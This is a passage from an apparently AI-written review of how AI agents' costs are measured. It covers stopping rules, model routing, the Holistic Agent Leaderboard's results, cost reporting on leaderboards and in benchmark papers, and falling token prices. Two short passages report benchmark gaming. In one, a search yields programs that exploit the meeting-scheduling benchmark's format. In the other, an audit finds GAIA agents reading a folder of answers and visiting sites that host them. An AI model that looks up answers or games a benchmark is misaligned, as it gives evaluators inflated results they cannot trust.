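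*Agentic Routing* (2026) notes that a weaker model can also make mistakes that later steps have to repair. *MTRouter* (2026) therefore trains its router on records of past runs to predict how the whole run will turn out. It performed better and cost less in total than earlier routers, although its cost model doesn't account for the lost cache.

### Stopping sooner

Coding agents often keep working after they have fixed the problem. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that in 82% of the runs where the model Qwen3-Coder reached a correct fix on SWE-bench Verified, its first edit to the source code already passed the benchmark's tests. The agent can't see those tests, so it has to use weaker evidence to decide when to stop.

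*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents summaries of successful fixes from a separate set of 207 issues. After each edit or test, the agent rated its confidence in the current fix, using the most similar past case as a guide. It stopped if the rating was high enough. For agents that generate several candidate fixes, *EET* also checked whether to generate another. Across three coding agents and two models, total cost fell by 19% to 55%, and the number of issues solved never fell by more than one in 500. One agent's accuracy rose by more than seven points, so the summaries may have helped it find fixes as well as stop earlier.

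The comparison can't establish that accuracy stayed within a fraction of a point. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, calculate that detecting even a two-point change in accuracy from fresh runs takes about 1,200 tasks, more than twice the size of SWE-bench Verified. They instead recorded complete runs and checked what each agent would have submitted if it had stopped earlier. Because both results come from the same run, 56 tasks are enough to detect a change of that size.

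Their main rule stops an agent once its own tests have passed twice on the same version of the code. In a prespecified replication, the rule cut cost by 23% and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. However, the data could not rule out a loss of more than two points, the limit they had set as acceptable.

Developers can also train the model itself to work at lower cost. On one GAIA question, a model trained with *CARE-PO* (2026) answered after 3 tool calls, while the original model used 12 to 16.

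### Whether savings carry over

Small development sets make it easy to pick the wrong design. For each of eight benchmarks, Kumar and colleagues took the design that scored highest on the validation cases and retested it on new ones. Three of the eight lost more than ten percentage points. On a test about assigning people to teams, the top design fell from 80% to 62%, while another design on the frontier fell only from 76% to 70%. With 50 validation cases, chance can shift a score near 80% by about six points, and a search tends to select whichever design was luckiest. The largest drop, from 78% to 42% on medical calculations, is too big for luck alone to explain. The validation cases for that benchmark were probably unrepresentative of the test cases.

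A search may also exploit the format of a benchmark. Kumar and colleagues had a model write and revise workflows for several tasks, and for some of them it produced programs that never call a language model. One such program raised accuracy at scheduling meetings from 37% to 100% and reduced the model cost to zero. Most of these programs worked on new questions from the same benchmark, but they extract details by matching patterns in the text, so they could fail on requests in a different format.

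Stopping an agent early can affect accuracy differently in different scaffolds, even when the model and tasks stay the same. The two-pass stopping rule of Yang and colleagues lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 points in SWE-agent. In SWE-agent, the model changed its code after the stopping point in 40% of the affected runs, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent, so stopping early discarded more useful repairs. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more code than they fixed, so the rule improved accuracy.

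Some savings do transfer between models. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on runs of Qwen3.6-27B to recognise attempts likely to fail. It also worked on three other models, and stopping the flagged runs saved 15% to 20% of tokens. All the tests used SWE-bench Verified, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work. The target was to stop at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Even within that limit, a model that solves two-thirds of its tasks could lose about three percentage points of accuracy.

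## What did the Holistic Agent Leaderboard find?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University, is the most complete attempt so far to compare agents on both cost and accuracy. In its 2025 results, the most expensive agents were rarely the most accurate, and changing the scaffold could make an agent several times more expensive. Most results come from a single run, so the large differences in cost are more reliable than the small differences in accuracy. The team has since paused adding new models.

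Princeton University's *About HAL* presents the project as a response to the problems raised in *AI Agents That Matter*. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which has the same two lead authors as that paper, gives the full account. The team released it in October 2025 and later published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

### How HAL measures cost

HAL's harness is a program that tests whole agents, unlike the harness inside an agent. It keeps the agent's scaffold separate from the benchmark, which supplies the tasks, any files they need and the code that scores the answers. The agent only has to provide one Python function that takes tasks and returns answers, so developers can run several agents on several benchmarks with little rewriting. Each task runs in its own isolated environment. Using hundreds of cloud machines at once cut evaluation time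 from weeks to hours.

A logging tool called Weave records every model call and labels it with its task. The harness then adds up the tokens and multiplies them by the prices in a fixed table. The harness won't start a run if the table has no price for the model. The published results use prices from 24 September 2025, when reading a million tokens and writing 20,000 cost $16.50 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 11 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

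### What the team ran

Kapoor and colleagues report 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. They tested some models at two reasoning settings, which makes 12 configurations on most benchmarks. Three benchmarks have results for two scaffolds, and the other six have results for one. This was still more systematic than earlier work, which had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

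HAL's frontier is a convex hull, in which straight lines join the best agents, because a user can split tasks between two agents. On the programming benchmark USACO, for example, no single agent beat GPT-4.1 (45.0% for $28.10) on both accuracy and cost. But splitting the tasks evenly between DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini would solve about 48.6% for the same money, so GPT-4.1 is not on the frontier.

The table shows the most accurate agent and the most expensive run on each benchmark in the main analysis. "Low" and "High" are reasoning settings, and the costs are for the whole benchmark.

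| Benchmark | Tasks | Most accurate agent | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | o3: 38.8%, $15 | Opus 4.1 High: 13.8%, $780 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | Opus 4.1: 51.1%, $412 | Opus 4.1 High: 42.2%, $510 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | GPT-5: 62.8%, $360 | Opus 4.1 High: 25.4%, $1,474 |
| Online Mind2Web (live websites) | 300 | GPT-5: 42.3%, $171 | Sonnet 4 High: 39.3%, $1,610 |
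| SciCode (scientific code) | 65 | o3: 9.2%, $111 | Opus 4.1: 7.7%, $625 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | o3: 33.3%, $12 | Opus 4.1 High: 26.5%, $34 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software issues) | 50 | o4-mini Low: 54.0%, $259 | Opus 4.1: 54.0%, $1,790 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56.0%, $42 | Opus 4.1: 54.0%, $180 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | GPT-5: 69.7%, $64 | Opus 4.1: 48.2%, $276 |

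### Expensive agents were rarely worth the money

The most expensive run never scored higher than all the others on any benchmark. On SWE-bench, it tied with three cheaper agents, one of which cost a seventh as much. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would have ranked all four equally.

Kapoor and colleagues say that the most costly model run was on the frontier in one of the nine benchmarks. They mean the most expensive model, Opus 4.1, on CORE-Bench Hard. But Opus 4.1 at its high reasoning setting cost more and scored lower there than the run on the frontier, so by their tables, no benchmark's most expensive run was on its frontier. Much of this is due to price per token. Input to Opus 4.1 cost 12 times as much as input to GPT-5, and Opus does better when the frontier is drawn using tokens instead of cost.

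AssistantBench probably overstates the gap between the scores of o3 and Opus 4.1. Its instructions tell agents not to guess, and Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the right information. A more lenient instruction might have raised its score, though o3 would still have been about 50 times cheaper.

On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. That is roughly what one would expect if cost and accuracy were unrelated. Among 12 such agents, about three on average would not be dominated, meaning that no other agent was both cheaper and more accurate, and the convex hull would exclude some of those three. If more expensive agents had always been more accurate, none of the 12 would have dominated another.

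Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven of the nine benchmarks. GPT-5 and o4-mini Low followed with four each. An agent can be on the frontier even if it solves few tasks. HAL's frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a user can always choose to run nothing, so it always includes the agent with the most solved tasks per dollar. On SciCode, Flash was on the frontier after solving one problem out of 65 for $5.

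### More reasoning did not reliably help

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting 36 times, using the same model and scaffold within each comparison. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 comparisons. According to the paper's tables, accuracy fell in 17, stayed the same in 4 and rose in 15, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that more reasoning reduced accuracy in a majority of runs.

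The results differ by model. For the three Claude models, "high" meant an allowance of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, compared with no reasoning at all. Their accuracy fell in 13 of 24 comparisons and rose in 9. For o4-mini, accuracy fell in 4 of 12 and rose in 6, with a jump from 30.9% to 58.0% on USACO. (OpenAI doesn't publish what its settings mean in tokens, so nobody can match them to Anthropic's.)

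The HAL result is compatible with the rising scores that McFadyen and colleagues found, because they raised the whole token budget, while the HAL comparison changed only the reasoning setting. The result is a reason not to assume that a higher reasoning setting will improve accuracy on any particular task.

A higher reasoning setting didn't always cost more, either. It was cheaper in 14 of the 36 comparisons, including all six on SWE-bench. A model that reasons longer before acting may need fewer steps, and each step it avoids saves processing the transcript again. Some agents may also have stopped sooner without finishing the task.

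### The scaffold changed the cost more than the model did

To show how much scaffolds matter, Kapoor and colleagues compare two agents on Online Mind2Web. GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and scored about two points lower. These agents differ in both model and scaffold, but the full results separate the two effects.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
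|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

Sonnet 4 cost 6.4 times as much with Browser-Use as with SeeAct. Within SeeAct, Sonnet 4 cost only 44% more than GPT-5. Most of the ninefold cost difference between Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use and GPT-5 with SeeAct therefore came from the scaffold.

The scaffold also changed which model did better. GPT-5 led in SeeAct, but Sonnet 4 led in Browser-Use. All the Claude models scored higher in Browser-Use, and all the OpenAI models except GPT-4.1 scored higher in SeeAct. An evaluator who tested only one scaffold would have drawn the wrong conclusion about some of the models.

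In a comparison like the HumanEval baselines, the team ran o4-mini Low on SciCode both with tools and with a plain prompt that only asked for the solution. With tools, it solved three of the 65 problems for $46.30. With the plain prompt, it solved six for $1.74, which tied the best tool-using agent on the benchmark, an agent that cost 64 times as much. Six solved problems are too few to show that tools hurt accuracy, but these results give no reason to pay for them.

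A cheaper scaffold can also cost more per solved task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared its own general-purpose scaffold with specialised ones on CORE-Bench and SWE-bench. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the specialised scaffolds were more accurate in 20 of 24. On SWE-bench, GPT-4.1 solved one issue for $52 with the general scaffold and 22 issues for $394 with the specialised one, or about $18 per issue.

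### How far to trust the numbers

The team ran most configurations only once because runs were expensive. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, chance can easily shift a score by seven points, enough to change many of the agents' rankings.

Some of the results have already changed. In the ICLR paper, Opus 4.1 scored 54% for $1,790 with the specialised SWE-bench scaffold, but Princeton University's *HAL* site now lists it at 68% for $1,351. The new score would break the four-way tie in favour of an expensive model. On USACO, o4-mini Low rose from 30.9% to 53.1%. The SWE-bench change could be luck, but the USACO change of 22 points on 307 problems is too large for that, so something in the setup probably changed.

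Costs are steadier when added up over a benchmark. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team ran each task five times and scored how consistently each agent used resources. The score is e⁻ᵛ, where *v* is the standard deviation of resource use between runs divided by the mean, averaged over measures such as cost and time. The 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* score between 0.68 and 0.81, which means their resource use varies by roughly 21% to 39% on a single task. Over 50 tasks of similar size, most of that variation would average out, leaving about 3% to 6%. Variation between runs therefore can't explain a ninefold difference in cost, though it could explain a two-point difference in accuracy.

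The SWE-bench costs have a larger problem, because the specialised scaffold reuses cached text but HAL priced that text at the full input rate. In the Claude Fable 5.2 example priced earlier, ignoring the cache would make the run at least eight times as expensive. The published SWE-bench costs are therefore too high, perhaps by a lot, and the cost ratios between models may also be wrong because providers discount cached text differently.

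Some of the accuracy scores also have problems that more runs wouldn't fix. The original TAU-bench Airline set has errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, but the HAL results include them. The HAL team also spent about $1,000 testing a scaffold from TAU-bench's official repository, then threw out the results after discovering that the scaffold's prompt contained examples from the test set.

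On GAIA, the general scaffold beat the specialised one for six of the nine configurations tested with both, the reverse of the pattern on CORE-Bench and SWE-bench. A later audit reported by Princeton University may explain part of this. It found that the general scaffold gave agents access to a folder containing the GAIA answers, and that agents often went straight to websites that hosted them. Looking up answers is likely to make an agent appear more accurate and cheaper than it really is. The audit also found faults that would lower scores, including a missing component that made the agent fail every task with an Excel file.

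The team found some of these problems by using a language model to search the logs for set patterns of behaviour and checking samples by hand. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. HAL counts these tasks as ordinary failures and includes the money spent on them in the agent's cost.

HAL has no reliable figures for speed. Running hundreds of tasks in parallel causes delays that an ordinary user wouldn't see, and running them one after another would take weeks. The results also cover models from 2025 and, in the main analysis, at most two scaffolds per benchmark, so they can't show how often expensive agents are worth their price in general.

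### What it takes to keep HAL current

Princeton University now reports a total of 26,597 runs, almost 5,000 more than in the paper. In the paper, the team planned to keep testing updated models over the following two years, but it has since paused updates with new models and is concentrating on measuring reliability.

The reliability work covers fewer benchmarks in more depth. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and the corrected part of TAU-bench, using 12 measures of whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with faults and reworded instructions, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids harmful mistakes. Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved only slightly. The work addresses HAL's single-run problem but doesn't replace its cost comparison, because the tracker's main table shows how much resource use varies but not what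 each agent costs.

The newest models among HAL's top results date from late 2025. Someone choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra in December 2026 can't look them up there. The older comparisons are still useful as evidence about how to evaluate agents.

The cost of adding a model varies widely and is highest for the expensive models whose value is most in question. In HAL's results, testing Gemini 2.0 Flash once on eight of the benchmarks cost about $47. Testing Opus 4.1 on the same eight, with the same scaffolds, cost about $5,000, and the team left it out of the ninth because of the price. Running each task five times, as in the reliability study, would raise the cost for Opus to about $25,000.

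Maintaining the leaderboard takes labor as well as money. Kapoor and colleagues describe a provider that replaced the DeepSeek R1 model with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch were not comparable. OpenAI removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on, so their developers had to rewrite them. A bug in the logging tool took months to fix, even with direct access to the company's engineers. Someone also has to update the prices, look for leaked answers and replace benchmarks that agents have solved, which the team says include CORE-Bench. The harness is open source, so other groups could take over the testing, but they would have to do this work too.

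Testing agents on fewer tasks would make evaluation cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results from HAL and another leaderboard to test whether a subset of tasks could rank agents correctly. The method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while largely preserving the rankings, even for scaffolds whose results weren't used to choose the tasks.

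Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable, which is a problem for HAL because its frontier is a convex hull and so depends on how large the differences between agents are. Rankings by accuracy and cost would be enough to draw an ordinary Pareto frontier. Ndzomga also tested only rankings by accuracy, and tasks of medium difficulty may not give a fair estimate of what an agent costs on easy and hard ones. A leaderboard could use the smaller set of tasks to decide which new agents deserve a full test, but it would still have to pay for full tests to place them on HAL's frontier.

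## How widely is cost reported now?

By late 2026, several well-known leaderboards publish cost next to accuracy, and some new benchmark papers plot one against the other. However, leaderboards rarely require a cost figure for listing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) said in April that most leaderboards still did not plot accuracy against cost.

### What the leaderboards publish

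Besides HAL, at least five ongoing projects report what agents or models cost. The Open Agent Leaderboard tests whole agents on six existing benchmarks. Arena runs Agent Arena, which measures cost on tasks that users bring. OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, publishes the OpenHands Index. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, also reports cost. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has an index of coding agents. Amplifying, a site that compares such agents, summarises the index's method.

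| Leaderboard | What it compares | How it counts cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Leaderboard | Agents and models | Average dollars per task over six benchmarks |
| Agent Arena | Models | Dollars per user task, for at most the first three tasks in a session |
| OpenHands Index | Models in one scaffold | Dollars and run time on five kinds of software work |
| ARC-AGI | Models at several reasoning settings | Dollars per task at public retail prices |
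| Artificial Analysis | Coding agents and models | Average dollars per completed task at retail prices, over three runs |

The Open Agent Leaderboard ranks agents by success rate and shows cost in the next column. Its top entry, an OpenAI scaffold running Claude Opus 4.5, succeeds on 73% of tasks and costs $8.54 per task. The fourth-place entry, a simple loop running Gemini 3 Pro, succeeds on 62% and costs 66 cents per task. The expected cost per success is roughly $11.70 for the first and $1.06 for the second. With Opus, the same loop still succeeds on 62% of tasks but costs $3.78 per task.

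Arena based its cost figures on over 1.7 million user sessions, which it divided into tasks. Four exchanges about rearranging sheet music for violin, for example, might count as one task. Later tasks in a session cost more because the model processes the earlier conversation again, and people stay longer with models they like. Averaging over whole sessions would therefore make a popular model look expensive, so Arena counts at most the first three tasks in each session. The figures are a poor guide to what the fourth or tenth task would cost. Users also choose their own tasks, so the models aren't compared on identical ones.

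ARC Prize tests many models at several reasoning levels and joins the results with a line, producing something close to the curve Brown asked for. Cost is most informative when scores are close. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the three best entries for the public ARC-AGI-3 games have reported scores of 99.0%, 99.9% and 100.0%, at costs of $400, $654 and $2,986.

These dollar costs aren't interchangeable. Amplifying lists Artificial Analysis's figures as $4.62 per task for Claude Code, with an index score of 77.2, and $4.33 for OpenAI's Codex, with a score of 65.3. Codex is cheaper per task by these figures. But if they count every task the agent finished, rightly or wrongly, and the index is roughly a success rate, Claude Code would be cheaper per solved task, at about $5.98 compared with $6.63 for Codex.

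Averaging costs over several benchmarks can hide even more, because the cheapest model on one benchmark may be expensive on another. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of testing three models, using figures taken from the OpenHands Index in June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive on SWE-bench Verified, at $935 for the full set, but by far the cheapest at building programs from scratch, at $64. Claude 5 was the cheapest on SWE-bench Verified, at $715, but cost $1,305 on GAIA, compared with $122 for GPT-5.5.

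A dollar average also gives the most weight to whichever benchmark costs the most. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) report in *AstaBench*, a suite of scientific research tasks, that their agent Asta v0 costs an average of $3.40 per problem. Nearly all of that comes from one of the four task categories, carrying out whole research projects, which costs $12.57 per problem. The other three categories average 34 cents.

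*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which compares models on games, avoids this problem with a relative cost index. It divides a model's cost in each game by the average cost of all models in that game, then takes the geometric mean of the ratios. A model that costs twice the average in one game and half the average in another gets an index of 1, however expensive either game is.

### Does any leaderboard require cost?

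Voluntary reporting falls short of the 2024 proposal, in which Kapoor and colleagues said that agent evaluations must control for cost.

HAL comes closest to requiring cost reporting, since its harness won't start a run without a price for the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. This limit stops anyone from using unlimited retries to raise a score, but one entry can still cost a thousand times as much as another. ARC Prize is less strict with its community leaderboard, where two of the 22 entries list no cost, including one that ARC Prize submitted.

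Bragg and colleagues make accounting for cost one of their five principles for testing agents, but their benchmark, *AstaBench*, includes some commercial products with the cost left blank. One of them, the research assistant Elicit, scored 85.5% on a test of long answers to scientific questions, within three points of the best result. Elicit offered no programming interface, so outsiders could not get the token counts needed to calculate its cost. Requiring cost data would have removed one of the strongest tools from the comparison. A leaderboard for coding agents on Hugging Face includes agents without cost data but plots them to the right of a dividing line.

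Other leaderboards differ in how much detail they give about cost. Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard*, written for an early version of the command-line benchmark, tells entrants to keep the default time limits. Ndzomga found that the leaderboard for version 2.0 lacked HAL's detail on the cost of each run. People who submit to the Open Agent Leaderboard run its evaluation software, which produces a cost report along with the results. This may work better than a rule requiring entrants to report cost, because they have nothing extra to do.

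Displaying cost can change what people build, even without a requirement. The AstaBench leaderboard breaks ties in favour of the cheaper entry, and *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes agents designed for several price levels on that leaderboard. One of these agents scored 85.3% on a set of data-science programming problems at 3.7 cents per problem, while an entry using a standard agent loop scored 84.9% at 24.7 cents.

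### What benchmark papers disclose

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents. They reported that none of the eight agent benchmark papers disclosed the cost of running the agents.

Each paper received 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) on each of five fields: the exact benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Its overall score was the average of the fields that applied to it. To score 1 on cost, a paper had to give token counts, a dollar cost at a stated rate, or the time taken. The agent papers averaged 0.38 overall and exactly zero on cost, while the older benchmarks averaged 0.66 overall.

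Seven of the eight agent papers appeared before Kapoor and colleagues made their proposal in July 2024, so they aren't evidence of whether researchers followed it. The eighth, MLE-bench, in which agents enter machine-learning competitions, appeared in October 2024. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi mistakenly gave it a zero for cost because they couldn't open the web version of the paper and scored it from the abstract and the code repository's introduction. Hugging Face quotes the paper as reporting 1,800 hours of GPU time for one run, with 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens for the model o1-preview. Under the audit's rules, that deserves full marks.

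AgentBench probably deserved partial credit as well. Its paper gives the approximate number of model calls, and the published scoring rules allow half a point for such a figure. Correcting both scores would raise the average cost score from zero to 0.19, which is still very low.

The comparison with older benchmarks is less reliable. The programming benchmark MBPP received full marks for reporting the computing used in *training*, but SWE-bench received zero despite reporting the same kind of information. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that one auditor scored every paper in a single pass, that another auditor could reasonably change several scores, and that a sample of twelve papers is only a pilot. They examined only the paper that introduced each benchmark, not later papers that used it.

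Several benchmark papers from the second half of 2026 do much better:

- *TraceBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the cause of a change in time-series data, lists the price of input, cached and output tokens for each model. Its plots show how much both accuracy and cost varied over five repetitions.
- *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026) covers 3D game development. One agent scored 1.3 points below the best result and cost $7.99 per task instead of $24.88.
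- *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares 21 configurations of computer-using agents on score, time and cost together. Eight of them are on the joint frontier.

These papers show that detailed cost reporting is practical, though a few good examples can't establish how common it is.

### What developers disclose

AI developers publish benchmark scores in model cards or system cards, documents that accompany a new model. ARC Prize says that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI results on model cards in 2025. ARC Prize's own listing also gives the cost of the scores it has verified, whether or not the developer's card does. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task.

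OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-5.5 that the model used fewer tokens than its predecessor, but readers would need the token counts to work out what each score cost.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi believe that companies tend to publish costs and academics tend to leave them out. They scored no company reports, so this is only an impression.

Independent testers fill some of the gap. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists cost, tokens and time per task beside each score. In September, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% at $1.29 per task, and the next two models were within a point of it, a difference of at most four of the 500 tasks. A buyer would therefore learn more from the costs than from the ranking.

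### Evaluation is expensive

A single test of an agent can cost thousands of dollars. Hugging Face estimates about $5,500 to run o1-preview once through MLE-bench. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs around $9,500. About $8,000 of that pays for the agent's model calls and $1,320 for another model to grade the work. (A cost report should keep the two apart, since someone using the agent wouldn't pay for the grading.)

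Recording tokens adds almost nothing to the cost of an evaluation run, so the expense of evaluation is a poor reason to omit the cost of a run that has already happened. It explains much better why outsiders don't fill in missing figures, since they would have to pay for the whole run again. Controlling for cost is even more expensive because it requires running simple baselines at the same budget.

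Hugging Face calculates that running every HAL evaluation eight times would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. ARC Prize, which relies on donations, uses a single run for each result.

Ndzomga added up the costs of HAL's own runs, including some that the team made after writing its paper, and got a total of $46,000 for 242 agent runs, or about $190 per run. Hugging Face also cites this total, but mistakenly describes it as the cost of an independent reproduction of HAL. Ndzomga puts the typical cost of taking one agent through the selected HAL benchmarks at roughly $800. A small laboratory could afford that once, but probably not for every new model with several scaffolds.

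Evaluators have found it harder to save on testing agents than on testing ordinary language models. For HELM, a large collection of question-and-answer tests, researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Ndzomga's method of selecting tasks saves far less on agents, and each remaining task still needs a complete run with many model calls.

Shi and colleagues try to shorten the runs themselves. They train two classifiers on earlier agents' runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted result. On SWE-bench Verified, this stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and their ranking barely changed.

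The method makes cost harder to report, though, because when an evaluator stops a run early, nobody learns what the agent would have spent on the rest of it. An agent that keeps testing long after it has fixed the problem would look cheaper than it is. A leaderboard that used this method would still need a sample of complete runs to estimate cost.

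## Is a dollar cost a sound measure when prices keep changing?

A current dollar cost is the right measure for someone choosing an agent, but an old one can mislead. Companies rarely change the price of a model they already sell, so the cost of a run usually stays accurate for a while. Comparisons with other agents go out of date much faster, because new models reach the same score for less money. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing token counts, which let readers apply current prices to old runs.

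### The case against dollars

A benchmark result should stay fixed. If an agent solved 60 of 100 tasks last year, repeating the test this year should give about the same score. But the cost can change overnight, even with the same agent and tasks. Kapoor and colleagues raise this problem themselves in the 2024 paper, and add that dollar costs don't compare models on equal terms because some developers benefit from economies of scale.

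The price of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell by 80% after release, as Kapoor and colleagues note in their later paper on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) lists o3's June 2025 price as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, which implies $10 and $40 before the cut.

HAL's published costs use prices from September 2025, after OpenAI cut the price of o3. On ScienceAgentBench, o3 had the highest score, 33.3%, for $12. At the original price, the same run would have cost about $60, well above the $34 that HAL reports for the most expensive run on that benchmark. Without the price cut, the most accurate run would therefore also have been the most expensive, although o3 would have solved the same tasks.

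Claude Opus 4.1's standing is also sensitive to price. It was on HAL's frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one. Both counts come from the same runs, so the difference is due entirely to what Anthropic and its competitors charged.

Prices also differ between sellers of the same model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes a model that had several prices at release: the developer's discounted launch price, the price an aggregator recorded for the developer, and resellers' prices. Large customers may pay less than any of these under private agreements.

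A company could use its prices to improve its position on a leaderboard. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) excluded models listed at $0, which they took to be promotional offers. An agent built on such a model would cost nothing to run, so no paid agent could dominate it, however few tasks the free agent solved.

### How fast prices fall

Estimates of how fast prices fall range from almost nothing to a factor of 900 a year, mainly because researchers hold different things constant.

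Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year on average between January 2025 and July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found just one closed model in their data whose price had changed. The HAL paper's statement that model prices change frequently and often dramatically therefore describes a typical model poorly, though an average of 7% is consistent with a few large cuts like o3's.

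Prices fall faster when a buyer can switch to newer models. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and found that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year. All of that decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by market tier and found that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

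The steepest estimates of falling prices come from tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching an earlier model's score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens.

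| Source | What stays constant | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | The model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| Du | The market tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6 (mid-range), 1.9 (economy) |
| Zhu | Estimated capability, price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cost of the whole benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
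| Epoch AI | Benchmark score, price per token | Three years to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |

The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is the most useful, because they multiplied prices by the tokens each model used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also settles on a fall in cost of roughly 5 to 10 times a year. It calls Epoch's own 2025 figures less than ideal evidence, because they leave out reasoning models and may be inflated by models that had seen benchmark questions in training.

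Even the narrower range doesn't show how much the rate varies with model performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on the science questions, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. There is also much less evidence about agents than about question answering. For SWE-bench Verified, the one agent benchmark in the study, they estimate a 4.7-fold fall, based on only 13 data points. The 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half, so costs may not have fallen at all.

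The decline may have slowed. Zhu found no fall in the price per token for a given capability from January to July 2026, and could not establish a fall in the cost per completed task over the whole period. The second result is weak evidence because Zhu applied token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, too few to test that estimate.

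If costs do fall 5 to 10 times a year, a score that costs $100 to reach today will cost $10 to $20 in a year for a buyer willing to change models. A leaderboard with correct prices can therefore still mislead buyers if it lacks newer agents. Updating HAL's price table would correct outdated prices, but the missing agents are the larger problem.

Falling prices haven't made cost unimportant, either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by 3 to 18 times a year. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. They also estimate that roughly half of the progress on the science questions went along with higher spending. (That figure comes from models on the price and performance frontier. Among the seven record-setting models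 alone, controlling for cost made no difference.)

### What researchers and buyers need

Kapoor and colleagues answer the objection by separating two uses of benchmarks. In what they call model evaluation, researchers want to know whether a change in architecture or training data improved a model. They need measurements that stay stable over time, so they have good reason to avoid dollars and control for something like the computing used in training. In downstream evaluation, a developer is choosing a model or agent for a product. The developer will pay in dollars, so a price cut should affect the choice, and a cost figure frozen at old prices would hide it.

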